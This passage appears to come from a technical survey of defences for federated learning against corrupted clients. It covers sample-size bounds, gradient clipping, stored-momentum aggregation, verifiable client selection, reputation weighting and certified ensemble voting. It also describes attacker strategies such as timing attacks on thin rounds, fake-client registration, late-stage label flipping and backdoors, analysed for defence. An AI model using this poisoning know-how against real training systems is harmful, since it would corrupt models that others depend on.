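k_min = ln(4T/ε) / D(½, q), rounded up, plus 2.

If 20% of clients are corrupted, training lasts 500 rounds and the accepted risk is 1%, the minimum sample is 57 clients per round. Training for 10,000 rounds raises it only to 71. The corrupted share has a much larger effect, with a minimum of 26 clients at 10% corrupted and 601 at 40%. The population size has no effect unless the formula gives more clients than exist.

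The formula overestimates the number of clients needed. A direct binomial calculation for the same case gives about 40. Allouah and colleagues also prove that their minimum is the best possible up to a constant factor, but the constant is so large that in this example the proof rules out only samples of three or fewer. An operator who knows q and T would do better to compute the binomial sum than to rely on either bound.

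Above the minimum, a larger sample buys accuracy. With a good rule, the error that corrupted clients leave behind after long training is of the order of (c/k) · (σ²/h + G²), where σ² is the noise in each client's gradients, h is the number of training steps a client takes per round, and G² measures how much honest clients differ. More local steps average out the noise, though they do nothing about G². A larger sample reduces c/k, because the corrupted share in big samples stays closer to q. But c/k can never fall below q itself, so the gains run out. Allouah and colleagues place a second threshold at

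k_opt = max{1/(½ − q)², 3/q} · ln(4T/ε), rounded up, plus 2,

beyond which the error is within a constant factor of the best achievable and further clients barely help. For the running example it is 186. At the minimum of 57 clients, the condition makes the server guard against a corrupted share of 49%. At 186 clients it is 35%, and at 1,000 clients it is still 26%. The last step multiplies the communication by more than five for a gain of nine percentage points.

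The experiments used 150 clients. In the first experiment, 30 were corrupted, and the server trained an image classifier on FEMNIST for 500 rounds, using nearest neighbour mixing followed by a trimmed mean. Allouah and colleagues varied the sample size from 1 to 56 clients and found that training failed with fewer than 30.

The design of the test partly caused this failure. Whenever a sample contained more corrupted clients than the rule could withstand, the simulation gave them full control and set every model parameter to zero. A network of this kind can hardly learn again from all-zero weights, so one such round ruins a run. The hypergeometric formula gives a 61% chance of at least one such round in 500 when the server draws 21 clients per round, and about 6% when it draws 26. The experiment therefore confirms how often such samples occur, but it cannot show how much damage an actual attacker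 would do in one.

The second experiment had 15 corrupted clients. The formula gave minimum samples of 26 for 500 rounds on FEMNIST and 29 for 1,500 rounds on CIFAR-10, and the server trained at those sizes under four attacks. It had to set its rule to withstand 11 corrupted clients on FEMNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, although an average sample contained fewer than three. A trimmed mean that withstands 11 of 26 drops the 11 highest and 11 lowest values and averages the remaining four, which discards many honest values. Mixing the updates beforehand reduces this loss, because each of the four is then an average of several clients.

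### A broken guarantee is not yet a failed model

Setting the model to zero treats losing the rule's guarantee and damaging the model as the same event. Maric and Abbas separate them, calling a round exposed when the corrupted share of its participants reaches the rule's tolerance threshold. The guarantee no longer holds in an exposed round, but whether the model gets worse depends on the rule, the attack, the spread of the honest updates and the model's current state.

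If six of the ten sampled clients are corrupted and the attacker can falsify their updates, the six can move the median to any value. If the attacker has only flipped some labels in their training data, the six send updates of moderate size and can move the median no further than those updates. The next rounds with an honest majority may well repair that shift. The 96% figure is therefore the chance that the guarantee fails to hold at least once in 500 rounds. The chance of ruined training may be much lower, depending on what the attacker can do.

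A round can also lose its guarantee because too few clients take part. With four participants, for instance, Krum cannot withstand even one corrupted client. This matters in the networks Maric and Abbas consider, where clients connect through satellites or other intermittent links and the server does not choose how many take part. In their model, each client joins a round independently with probability p, and the chance of exposure is the hypergeometric formula averaged over all possible numbers of participants.

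Maric and Abbas prove that the risk need not rise steadily as participation falls, even though smaller samples vary more. With 20% of clients corrupted and a threshold of one half, the chance of exposure is 3.3% in a round with ten participants, 18% with four and 36% with two, but only 20% with one. Odd numbers are safer than the even numbers next to them because they cannot produce a tie: the chance is 5.8% with five participants and 10% with three. As p approaches zero, almost every round that has any participants has exactly one, so the risk approaches the overall share of corrupted clients. An operator therefore cannot infer the risk from the participation rate alone. This does not justify tiny samples, because a 20% risk per round is ruinous over a training run.

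The accumulation formula assumes that rounds are independent. This holds when the server draws clients at random, but may fail when a satellite's orbit or the weather determines which clients are online. If bad rounds tend to cluster, a run is less likely to include one than the formula predicts, but any that occur tend to come in succession, leaving the model no time to recover.

Maric and Abbas recommend that the server set a minimum number of participants and, when too few appear, skip the round or collect updates over several time slots until there are enough. They also suggest trimming more heavily in rounds with few participants. These measures take more time, just as larger samples require more communication. Two other methods let the server keep working with small samples.

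### Clipping the change between gradients

*Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) presents Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, a method that limits what corrupted clients can do in a round where they are the majority. It can withstand even a round in which every sampled client is corrupted.

The idea rests on a property of smooth loss functions. If the model moves a short distance, an honest client's gradient can change only a little: by at most L times the distance, where L is a constant of the loss function. A client that reports a bigger change is either corrupted or mistaken. The server therefore keeps a running estimate g of the gradient and asks clients only for changes to it. An ordinary round goes as follows:

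1. The server moves the model a small step in the direction opposite to g.
2. It draws a small sample of clients.
3. Each client computes its gradient at the new model and at the old one, on the same examples, and sends the difference.
4. The server shortens any difference that is longer than a cap. The cap is proportional to the distance the model has just moved.
5. It merges the shortened differences with a robust rule and adds the result to g.

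Suppose L is 10 and the model has just moved by 0.01. An honest difference is then at most 0.1 long. The main theorem sets the cap at twice that, 0.2, so the cap does not change honest differences. If all the sampled clients are corrupted and the rule's output is never longer than its longest input, they can shift g by at most about 0.2. Without the cap, they could shift it by any amount. As training settles, the steps get shorter and the cap shrinks with them.

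Small shifts could still add up over many rounds, so in each round there is a small probability that the server recomputes g from scratch. It draws a much larger group, asks each client for a gradient computed on all of its data, and replaces g with the robust aggregate of these gradients. These rounds don't use clipping, so the group must be large enough to keep corrupted clients within the aggregation rule's threshold even if the server draws all of them. With 200 corrupted clients among 1,000, and a rule that withstands any share below one half, that means more than 400 clients. If such a round happens once in a hundred, it adds about four clients per round on average.

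Malinovsky and colleagues prove that this method converges at the same rate, measured in rounds, as the best earlier methods with full participation. If honest clients have identical data, it reaches an exact solution for some classes of loss function. If their data differ, an error remains, as it does for every robust method. Small samples also slow training, because the more often a sample exceeds the rule's threshold, the shorter the steps the theorem allows.

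In the main experiment, 15 honest and 5 corrupted clients trained a simple classifier, and the server drew four of the 20 in each round. Every client held the whole dataset, which is the easiest case for a defence. In the paper's shift-back attack, the corrupted clients behaved honestly except in rounds where they were the majority. In those rounds, they sent the vector that would return the model to its starting point.

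With these numbers, three or more of the four sampled clients are corrupted in only 3.2% of rounds. Without clipping, these rounds were enough to keep the model stuck at its starting point, even though the server used the median with bucketing and the attackers behaved honestly in all other rounds. With clipping, the model converged to the exact solution and needed less total computation than a version in which all 20 clients took part in every round. The failure without clipping is better evidence than the zeroed model that a few bad rounds can destroy training, because here the damage came from updates that clients could really send.

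The method has drawn two criticisms. Allouah and colleagues point out that the error left by differences between clients grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability of a large round. To keep the amount of computation comparable with ordinary training, p has to be roughly one over the number of examples a client holds. With 1,000 examples per client, the remaining error could be roughly a thousand times the best achievable. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026) object in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* that complete gradients and large batches are impractical in deep learning.

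Malinovsky and colleagues acknowledge that this style of gradient correction does not work well for neural networks, and they offer a simpler recipe for such cases. The server subtracts the previous round's merged update from each client's new update, clips the differences, merges them with any existing robust method and adds the previous merged update back. They tested the recipe on MNIST digits with 20 clients that held differing data, 5 of them corrupted. Across four attacks and two robust rules, clipping matched or improved on the results without it, and neither rule withstood the shift-back attack unless clipping was used. They have no proof that the recipe works. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026), a later account by the first author, analyses the original method without requiring complete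 gradients, which partly answers the objection about how much work they take.

### Aggregating the momentum of absent clients

DeMoA, a method Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, prevents the corrupted majority from ever reaching the aggregation rule. The server stores every client's last contribution and applies the rule to all of these contributions in each round, including those from clients that did not take part.

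The stored contribution is a *momentum* vector, a running average of a client's recent gradients that gives older ones less weight. Robust methods often use momentum because individual gradients are noisy, and an attacker can hide a small but persistent bias in the noise. Averaging over time reduces the noise, which makes the bias harder to hide.

Each client takes part in a round with probability p, independently of the others. Write mᵢ for the stored vector of client i, gᵢ for its new gradient, and α for a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight new gradients get. The update is:

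- if client i takes part, mᵢ becomes (1 − αp) · mᵢ + α · gᵢ;
- if it does not, mᵢ becomes (1 − αp) · mᵢ;
- the server then applies the robust rule to m₁, …, m_N, the vectors of all the clients, and moves the model against the result.

A corrupted client can send any vector in place of the one in the first line, but it can replace only its own. Suppose that 5 of 25 clients are corrupted, and that three clients take part in a round, all of them corrupted. If a server aggregates only the fresh updates, 100% of the vectors it aggregates are corrupted. DeMoA's server has 25 vectors, of which 5 are corrupted, so the corrupted share is 20% in every round, the same as in the whole population, regardless of which clients take part.

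The factor (1 − αp) shrinks every client's stored vector, including those of absent clients. An alternative is to apply a smaller factor, 1 − α, only when a client takes part. On average, both versions give (1 − αp) times the old vector plus αp times the new gradient, which is ordinary momentum. In the alternative, however, the weight on the old vector depends on whether the client is sampled, and this adds variance of α²p(1 − p) times the squared length of that vector. Shrinking all the vectors by the same factor avoids this variance and gradually reduces the weight of old information. With α = 0.9 and p = 0.1, a client that is absent for ten rounds keeps 39% of its stored vector.

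Otsuka and colleagues tested this with 25 clients, 5 of them corrupted, under five attacks. The hardest setting had 10% participation. The clients trained ResNet-18, an image network, on CIFAR-10, with centred clipping as the robust rule. At 10% participation, an average round has two or three participants, and by the binomial formula the chance of a corrupted majority is 7.4%, or about one round in 13. Federated averaging with the same robust rule and a variant with momentum both collapsed within the first epoch (one pass over the training data). Malinovsky and colleagues' clipping method was more stable but less accurate, and when clients' data differed, its results varied widely and it sometimes failed altogether. DeMoA had the highest final accuracy in most settings.

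DeMoA performed poorly with some of the other robust rules. Otsuka and colleagues attribute this to low participation and many corrupted clients together exceeding what those rules can tolerate. Corrupted vectors never make up more than 20% of what the rule receives, but low participation probably makes the honest vectors differ more from one another, since some are fresh and some have faded. That wider spread would make corrupted vectors harder to detect.

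The theory has the same weakness. The proof covers any participation rate, and the remaining error does not grow as participation falls, a clear advantage over the clipping method. But the proof holds only if the corrupted share is below a limit. In the paper's simplified example, that limit is 1/(600(1 − p)), or about 0.2% at 10% participation. Otsuka and colleagues call the condition mild because the limit does not shrink to zero as participation falls. It is still about a hundredth of the 20% share in their experiments, so only the tests support the good results at that level. They also acknowledge that none of the five attacks was designed to exploit the stored vectors. This is an obvious opening for an attacker, because a corrupted vector stays on the server after its sender has left and fades slowly, like all the others.

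DeMoA adds no network traffic, but the server must store a vector the size of the model for every client. For a model with ten million parameters at four bytes each, that is 40 megabytes per client, or one gigabyte for 25 clients and 40 terabytes for a million phones. Otsuka and colleagues suggest compressing the vectors but leave this to future work.

Staleness is harder to fix than storage. A stored vector approximates a client's fresh gradient well only if the model has changed little since the client last took part. At 10% participation, the average gap between a client's rounds is ten rounds. If a server draws 1,000 phones from a million, the average gap is 1,000 rounds, so nearly all the stored vectors would be blank or long out of date. The proof also requires every client to take part in the first round, which no phone network could arrange. DeMoA therefore suits a few dozen or a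 few hundred known clients that come back regularly. With millions of phones, a server can easily include enough clients in each round to make a corrupted majority extremely rare, provided that the draw is random.

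## When the draw is not random

The odds in the previous section depend on every client, honest or corrupted, being equally likely to take part in a round. In practice, a server draws only from the available clients, and their owners can influence when they are available. An attacker can also register extra clients, and the server itself may rig the draw.

### Clients that are available more often

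Suppose that f of N clients are corrupted, that each corrupted client takes part in a round with probability p_B, and that each honest client does so with probability p_H. An average round then has f·p_B corrupted participants and (N − f)·p_H honest ones. The corrupted share among participants is therefore about

f·p_B / (f·p_B + (N − f)·p_H),

a formula that Maric and Abbas give for attackers who can influence their own participation. If the two rates are equal, they cancel and leave f/N. If 10 of 100 clients are corrupted and take part 30% of the time, while honest clients take part 10% of the time, an average round has three corrupted participants and nine honest ones. The corrupted share is 25%, although only 10% of the population is corrupted.

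Only the ratio of the attackers' availability rate to the honest clients' rate matters. Attackers need to be nine times as available as honest clients to make up half of an average round if 10% of clients are corrupted, and 99 times as available if 1% are.

If corrupted clients' availability triples, the chance of at least one corrupted majority in 500 rounds rises from 7% to almost 100% with ten clients per round, but only to about 2% with 50. Allouah and colleagues' formula then gives a minimum sample of 87 clients, up from 26, for a 1% risk over 500 rounds. An operator should therefore use the corrupted share of the *available* clients in these formulas, although that share is harder to estimate than the corrupted share of the population.

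A threefold difference is easy to imagine, because phones join training only while they are charging and on wi-fi. For most honest owners that means at night, but an attacker can leave a phone plugged in all day. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues make this point about Gboard, Google's keyboard app, in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), and also measure the effect of extra availability.

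Tolpegin and colleagues split CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) at random among 50 clients. In each of 200 rounds, the server drew five clients and combined their updates by plain averaging. Corrupted clients relabelled every example of one class as another, such as dogs as cats, and otherwise followed the protocol. The researchers tracked the model's recall on the relabelled class, which is the share of that class's test images the model still recognised.

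The timing of the attack mattered a great deal. When 10% of clients were corrupted and attacked only before round 75, recall dropped during the attack, recovered soon afterwards and usually ended where it would have been without the attack. When attacks began at round 75, recall swung sharply from round to round, and the final model depended heavily on which clients took part in the last round. If that round included at least one corrupted client, recall was on average 12 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than if it included none.

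In the availability test, from round 75 onwards, each of the five places in each round went to a corrupted client with probability α, which ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. The damage grew with α, and recall losses exceeded 20% when at least a tenth of the clients were corrupted. Below a tenth, α made little difference, because two corrupted clients can fill at most two of the five places, however often they are online. A sample much larger than the number of corrupted clients therefore limits the damage they can do by being online more often.

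These values of α are extreme. With 10% of clients corrupted, the formula above gives α = 0.6 only if attackers are 13.5 times as available as honest clients, and α = 0.9 only if they are 81 times as available. Most rounds in the test had a corrupted majority, so a robust rule would have had no guarantee either. The experiment shows that unequal availability can do serious damage, but it gives little indication of how much damage a threefold difference would do.

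### Waiting for a thin round

An attacker that can choose when to participate does not need to raise its average participation. Maric and Abbas describe attackers who stay away while many honest clients are online and then appear together in a *thin* round, one with few participants.

Suppose 30 of 200 clients are corrupted. If 30% of the honest clients join a round, there are 51 honest participants, and the attackers would make up 37% of the round if they all joined. If only 3% of the honest clients join, there are about five honest participants, and the attackers would make up 85%. A lone corrupted client also gains from waiting for a small round, since under plain averaging its update has a weight of 1/6 in a round of six clients, compared with 1/50 in a round of 50.

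Maric and Abbas simulated a population of this size using the median as the robust rule, but their attackers joined at random. At 30% participation the error fell below 0.001, while at 3% it stayed near 0.01. When the server skipped rounds with fewer than eight participants, the error spikes disappeared but training slowed. When it instead held updates until eight had arrived, the spikes disappeared without slowing training.

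Neither remedy would stop attackers who time their arrival. If all 30 attackers join a quiet round with only five honest clients, the server counts 35 participants, and the round does not look short of clients. Maric and Abbas also suggest capping the weight of clients whose participation rate is far from normal. That would limit attackers who are always online, but could miss those who participate at a normal rate and join only quiet rounds.

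### Fake clients

An attacker can raise the corrupted share before the server draws any clients by registering fake ones. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) distinguishes these fake clients from real devices that an attacker has taken over. Fake clients are easier to create because free emulator software can run many fake phones on one machine, with no anti-malware software to evade, while each compromised client requires breaking into a real device. Adding 850 fakes to 3,400 honest clients brings the corrupted share to 20%. Without fakes, the attacker would have to take over 680 of the 3,400 real devices to reach that share.

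A fair draw passes this 20% straight on to the average round. Fakes can also stay online permanently. If they are three times as available as real phones, their share of participants rises to 43%. (They are a threat to group votes as well, where the server assigns clients to groups by user identifier.)

Fake devices hold no real data, so they cannot easily produce updates that look honest. Mozaffari and colleagues propose a hybrid attack to get round this. The attacker compromises a few real devices, trains an image generator on their data, and uses the generated examples to craft updates for the fake ones.

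Mozaffari and colleagues consider it infeasible to inject fake clients on a large scale into Gboard or Apple's Siri, which have protections against fake accounts, but think that apps built on third-party code may be vulnerable. The remedy is an identity check at registration, because no sampling method can distinguish fake clients from real ones.

### A server that picks its own sample

So far we have assumed that the server is honest. A dishonest server can pick the clients it wants, usually to get at private data. Many systems use *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Nguyen, Thai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* that a server can defeat this protocol by placing one victim among clients that it controls. The server knows all the other updates, so it can subtract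 them from the sum to get the victim's.

Even without accomplices, the server can approximate a victim's update by running one round with the victim and the next with the same group minus the victim, then subtracting the second sum of updates from the first. In a test with 50 clients, six per round, this let the server correctly tell whether a given picture was in the victim's training data 74% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

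*Lotto*, a system by Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024), takes the draw out of the server's hands. It relies on a *verifiable random function*, which turns an input and a private key into a random-looking value, together with a proof that anyone can check using the matching public key. A trusted registry issues the keys in advance. A round then goes as follows:

1. The server announces the round number, the population size n and the target sample size s. Clients refuse a round number that the server has used before, or an n below an agreed minimum.
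2. Each client feeds the round number and its private key into the function and gets a value and a proof.
3. If the value is below a public threshold, the client sends both to the server. Otherwise it sits the round out. The threshold lets through about 1.3 times as many clients as needed, because the number varies by chance.
4. The server is supposed to draw s of these candidates at random. It sends each of them the full list, with everyone's values and proofs.
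5. Each participant checks that the list has s names including its own, that every value is below the threshold and that every proof is valid. It leaves if any check fails.
6. The participants sign the list and check one another's signatures, so that the server cannot show different lists to different clients.

Each key has exactly one valid value per round, so a corrupted client with an unlucky value cannot forge a better one or try again. The minimum on n is needed because the threshold is proportional to s/n, so a server that understated the population would raise the threshold and let more of its accomplices through.

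The server can still bias the sample in only one way, by discarding only honest candidates in step 4. This can raise the expected corrupted share by a factor of about 1.3, from 0.5% to 0.65% with 1,000 accomplices among 200,000 clients and a sample of 200. Jiang and colleagues calculate that the chance of accomplices exceeding 5% of the sample is about one in eight million. A server free to choose the sample could fill all 200 places with accomplices. In tests with up to 700 clients, Lotto made rounds at most 10% longer.

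Nguyen and colleagues use the same kind of function but feed it a number that nobody could know in advance. The server and the clients compute this number from a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. They combine the headers of the blocks added during the previous round, at least one of which very probably came from an honest contributor. Clients whose values fall below the threshold report to the server, which commits to a list of participants on the blockchain. If the server leaves out a qualified client, that client can post its proof there to force its inclusion.

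The unpredictable input matters because clients in this scheme create their own keys. If selection depended only on keys and the round number, accomplices could wait until everyone else had registered and then try keys until they found some that won often. Lotto can use a plain round number because its registry generates the keys. The dispute step also stops the server from quietly dropping honest candidates, which it can do in Lotto. But the sample size varies, and each draw has to wait for the ledger to confirm it. Both schemes need little computation. With a million clients, Nguyen and colleagues' server needed 5.8 seconds per round to check the proofs.

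Both schemes stop a server from packing the sample with clients of its choice and stop clients from joining without being drawn. Neither lowers the corrupted share of the pool, so if a fifth of the eligible clients are fake, about a fifth of an average sample will be fake too. Lotto's registry may keep fakes out by requiring proof of identity, but that check is separate from the draw. The schemes also don't correct for availability, because an honest client whose phone is switched off cannot volunteer.

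The two schemes are also of limited value against poisoning. An honest server can draw at random without proofs, and a dishonest one can alter the model after the updates are merged, which neither scheme checks. The schemes are more useful where another mechanism protects the merging. In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), the server proposes candidates and secure hardware picks some of them at random to audit the training, though some of these auditors may be corrupted.

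### Choosing clients by reputation

Reputation systems give clients unequal chances of selection to try to reduce the attacker's share of participants. If 10% of clients are corrupted and the server draws them a tenth as often as honest ones, their share of participants falls to 1.1%. Of the selection methods considered here, only reputation systems can push the corrupted share of a sample below that of the pool.

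*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) weights the draw by each client's reputation, which starts at 1. When the model's error jumps, the server cuts the reputation of every client that took part in the previous round. Honest clients lose reputation too, but regain it in later successful rounds, while attackers keep losing it because the error keeps jumping after rounds they join.

The penalties work best when attackers are rare. With ten clients per round and 1% corrupted, an honest client initially shares about 9% of its rounds with an attacker. At 10% corrupted, it shares about 61%, so the penalties are much weaker evidence of who is to blame. A backdoor that does not affect ordinary accuracy would trigger no penalty.

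How reliable a reputation score is depends on the test used to compute it. Bouchiha and Blanc (2026), in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, compared several tests on 20 clients, six of which were planting a backdoor. They measured how often each test caught attackers and how often it wrongly rejected honest clients, and simulated the resulting reputations. On images of clothing, a test based on each update's effect on accuracy gave attackers a reputation of 0.12 when all clients had similar data, but 0.42 when their data differed. Honest clients scored about 0.8 in both cases.

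Weighting the draw by the scores for differing data would cut the attackers' share from 30% to 19%. Weighting it by the scores from Bouchiha and Blanc's own test, which compares updates with their neighbours, would cut it to 5%. DeepSight, a published defence, caught none of the attackers, who ended up with a reputation of 0.76.

The tests that did catch attackers also rejected honest clients 22% to 47% of the time under the backdoor attacks. Some of these rejections came from fixed quotas. Multi-Krum kept 13 of 20 updates in every round, so it rejected seven even when no client was corrupted.

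Attackers can also adapt. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who alternate between good and bad behaviour to keep an acceptable score. Given Tolpegin and colleagues' findings on late attacks, the obvious plan is to behave well for most of training and attack at the end. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) warns that clients can exaggerate their capabilities if the server selects for speed or data quality instead. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) adds that a server which prefers small updates can favour a backdoor trained in very small steps.

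Honest clients with unusual data are the hardest problem. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of training that gives more weight to clients on whose data the model does badly. Of the fifth of honest updates with the highest error, a filter based on update size rejected 22% to 36%, and around 90% under the worst attack on two of the four datasets. This setting is especially hard for such a filter because the extra weight makes those updates larger. But a reputation based on the filter's decisions would keep out the clients that the training was meant to help, and the model would learn even less from their data.

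Sun and colleagues did much better with a test that asks whether an update could have come from some mixture of the known classes. On average, it rejected at most 10% of the high-error honest updates, but it rejected 68% under the worst attack on a news dataset. The test requires the server to hold 20 trusted, labelled examples per class.

A gentler response is to reduce a suspicious client's weight instead of excluding it, as Younesi and colleagues do, so that an honest client can regain its influence. Lotto is another compromise, in which the server removes the worst-performing clients and draws at random from the rest. Removing the slowest 20% of clients, or the 20% with the least useful data, trained models about as fast as picking the best clients outright. If the server may be dishonest, it must be limited to removing a small share of clients. When 5% of clients are corrupted, a server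 that removes only honest ones can raise the corrupted share to 6.25% by removing a fifth of the pool, and to 20% by removing three quarters.

Reputation scores also depend on a client's past behaviour, and most phones take part in a training run at most once. If new clients start with the highest score, an attacker with a low score can register again to reset it. Reputation therefore suits a group of hospitals or banks, whose members are known and return every round, better than a large population of phones.

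## Voting among models trained on different groups of clients

Reputation scores and fair draws change how often corrupted clients take part, but every participating client still contributes to one shared model. A server can instead train a separate model with each of several groups of clients and have the models vote on every prediction. A corrupted client then affects only the models of its own groups. If it affects few enough of them, the server can prove that the attack did not change the winning label. Robust aggregation gives no such proof, because it limits how far the model's parameters move, and a small movement can still change a label.

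### Origins in defences for centrally held data

The idea comes from work on poisoned datasets held by a single owner. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) analysed bagging, a long-established method that trains many models on random subsamples of a dataset and takes a majority vote. They proved that the vote stays the same if the attacker modifies, deletes or inserts fewer than a certain number of examples. On MNIST, the vote provably classified 91.1% of test images correctly whatever an attacker did to 100 training examples.

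*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) used subsets that do not overlap. A hash function, which turns any input into an arbitrary-looking but repeatable number, assigns each example to one subset. The number depends on that example alone, so adding or removing an example does not move any others and affects only one model's vote. For at least half of the test images, the vote provably withstood more than 500 insertions or deletions on MNIST, but only nine on CIFAR-10. Later, *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaced bagging's random subsampling with a hash-based version, and *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) used each example to train several models.

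These guarantees hold only up to a certain number of poisoned examples, and in federated learning a single client can exceed any such limit. If 100 clients share the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 equally, each holds 500, far more than nine. A corrupted client could also invent extra examples, or ignore its data and send a false update. Hashing the examples would make this worse, because it would spread one client's examples across many subsets, where they could spoil many models. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) therefore groups clients instead of examples, and states its guarantee in terms of the number of corrupted clients.

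### Forming the groups and taking the vote

Their method, ensemble federated learning, has three steps:

1. The server draws k of the n clients at random to form a group, and repeats this for as many groups as it needs. A client can belong to several groups.
2. It trains one model with each group, using federated averaging or any other algorithm.
3. For each new input, every model predicts a label, and the most common label wins.

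*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls this version FLCert-P and adds FLCert-D, which assigns each client to exactly one group by hashing its user identifier. A client cannot change its identifier after registering, so it cannot move to another group.

Both versions fix the random seeds used in training, so that the same clients with the same data always produce the same model. The proofs compare a run with corrupted clients to a run without them, and require that every group without a corrupted client votes the same way in both.

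### The certificate for disjoint groups

The *certified number* for an input is the largest number of corrupted clients that provably cannot change its predicted label. Suppose a server trains 500 models on disjoint groups of clients and uses them to classify a handwritten digit. Without an attack, 400 models vote for 7, 60 vote for 1, and the other 40 are spread over the remaining digits.

At worst, a corrupted client takes complete control of its group's model. Since each client belongs to one group, m corrupted clients control at most m models. They do the most damage by switching m votes from label 7 to label 1, which leaves 400 − m votes for 7 and 60 + m for 1. Label 7 still wins by 231 to 229 with 169 corrupted clients, but 170 can force a tie at 230 votes each.

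FLCert-D settles ties in favour of the label with the lower index. Here that is 1, so the certified number is 169. If 1 had led 7 by the same margin, it would have won the tie and the certified number would be 170. In general, for a winner with n_y votes and a runner-up with n_z,

m* = (n_y − n_z − t)/2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if the runner-up has the lower index and 0 otherwise. The argument does not require the models to make independent errors, although shared errors can narrow the winning margin.

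A certified number measures how stable a label is, but a stable label can still be wrong. *Certified accuracy* at m is the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly and whose certified number is at least m. Test accuracy cannot fall below this share, whatever m corrupted clients do.

Experiments compute certified numbers from training runs without an attack, but an operator sees only votes that an attack may already have changed. The formula still works, because the proof needs only two runs that differ in at most m groups, and the operator can observe either one. If an operator sees 400 votes for 7 and 60 for 1, and knows that at most 169 clients are corrupted, they can conclude that clean training would also have produced a 7.

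### The certificate for random groups

With random groups, one corrupted client can spoil several models, so the calculation uses shares of groups. Imagine that the server trained a model on every possible group of k clients. Let p_y be the share of these models that vote for the winner and p_z the share that vote for the runner-up. If m clients are corrupted, C(n − m, k) of the C(n, k) possible groups contain none of them, where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. The spoiled share is therefore

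s = 1 − C(n − m, k)/C(n, k).

In the worst case, the winner loses s and the runner-up gains s. The winner stays ahead if p_y − p_z is greater than 2s, which gives the condition

p_y − p_z > 2 − 2 · C(n − m, k)/C(n, k).

With 1,000 clients in groups of two and vote shares of 80% and 12%, the same proportions as 400 and 60 out of 500, the gap is 0.68. The certified number is 187, because 187 corrupted clients spoil 33.9% of all pairs, just under half the gap. This is higher than for disjoint groups because some pairs contain two corrupted clients, while the disjoint certificate is based on the worst case, in which every corrupted client spoils a different group. Larger random groups tolerate far fewer corrupted clients. With ten clients per group, even a unanimous vote tolerates only 66, which spoil 49.6% of the groups.

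A server can rarely train a model on every possible group, since even 100 clients form 17 trillion groups of ten. It instead trains models on a random sample of groups, perhaps 500, and estimates the vote shares. It computes a lower bound on p_y from the number of models that vote for the winner, using a standard statistical method (Clopper–Pearson). It then uses one minus that bound as an upper bound on p_z and puts both bounds into the condition. If the lower bound on p_y is not above one half, the server abstains and certifies nothing for that input. Cao and colleagues set the bounds so that the chance of any wrong certificate in the test set was at most 0.1%.

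Estimating the shares lowers the certified number, as the table shows for 1,000 clients and 10,000 test inputs:

| Grouping | Certified number, vote shares 80% and 12% | Certified number, unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| 500 disjoint groups of two | 170 | 250 |
| Random groups of two, all trained | 187 | 292 |
| Random groups of two, 500 sampled | 103 | 270 |
| Random groups of ten, all trained | 40 | 66 |
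| Random groups of ten, 500 sampled | 21 | 60 |

(The figures for disjoint groups assume that the winner also wins ties.)

The guarantee applies to the vote over all possible groups, which the server only approximates when it trains models on a sample of them. An attacker who saw the sampled groups before choosing which clients to corrupt could corrupt one client in each of 250 groups and turn a unanimous vote of 500 models into a tie. The server therefore has to keep the groups secret or draw them after the attacker has chosen its clients.

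Cao and colleagues also proved that their certificate for random groups is *tight*: no larger certified number can be derived from the same bounds on the vote shares without knowing more about the training algorithm. If one more client is corrupted, some algorithm consistent with those bounds will produce a different label or a tie. The theorem does not show that a real attack with that many clients would succeed. A group of five clients whose updates the server merges by taking the median might well withstand one corrupted member, but the certificate does not take this into account.

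### Certified accuracy in experiments

The 2021 experiments split MNIST among 1,000 clients and trained 500 models on random groups of ten. Certified accuracy was 88% with 20 corrupted clients and reached zero at 61, just past the limit of 60 in the table. The other dataset, Human Activity Recognition (HAR), contains phone-sensor readings from 30 people, each treated as one client. Because only 435 pairs of clients were possible, the experimenters trained a model on every pair and did not have to estimate from a sample. Certified accuracy reached zero at nine corrupted clients, again matching the formula.

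A single model trained by federated averaging was more accurate than the ensemble when no client was corrupted, but its certified accuracy fell to zero with one corrupted client. Increasing the number of sampled groups from 100 to 500 improved the ensemble considerably, but a further increase to 1,000 made little difference.

FLCert-D with 500 disjoint groups certified 81% accuracy on MNIST when 100 of 1,000 clients were corrupted, which is five times as many corrupted clients as in the headline result from 2021. When clients held unequal mixes of digits, the best certified accuracy for 100 corrupted clients was 74%.

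Cao and colleagues also compared the two ways of grouping on both versions of MNIST and on a next-word task built from the posts of 80,000 Reddit users, using 500 groups each time. Disjoint groups gave higher certified accuracy when few clients were corrupted, and random groups did better when many were. This is because, as the table shows, sampling greatly lowers the limit for random pairs when the vote is divided (103 against 170 for disjoint pairs), but random pairs have the higher limit when the models agree (270 against 250).

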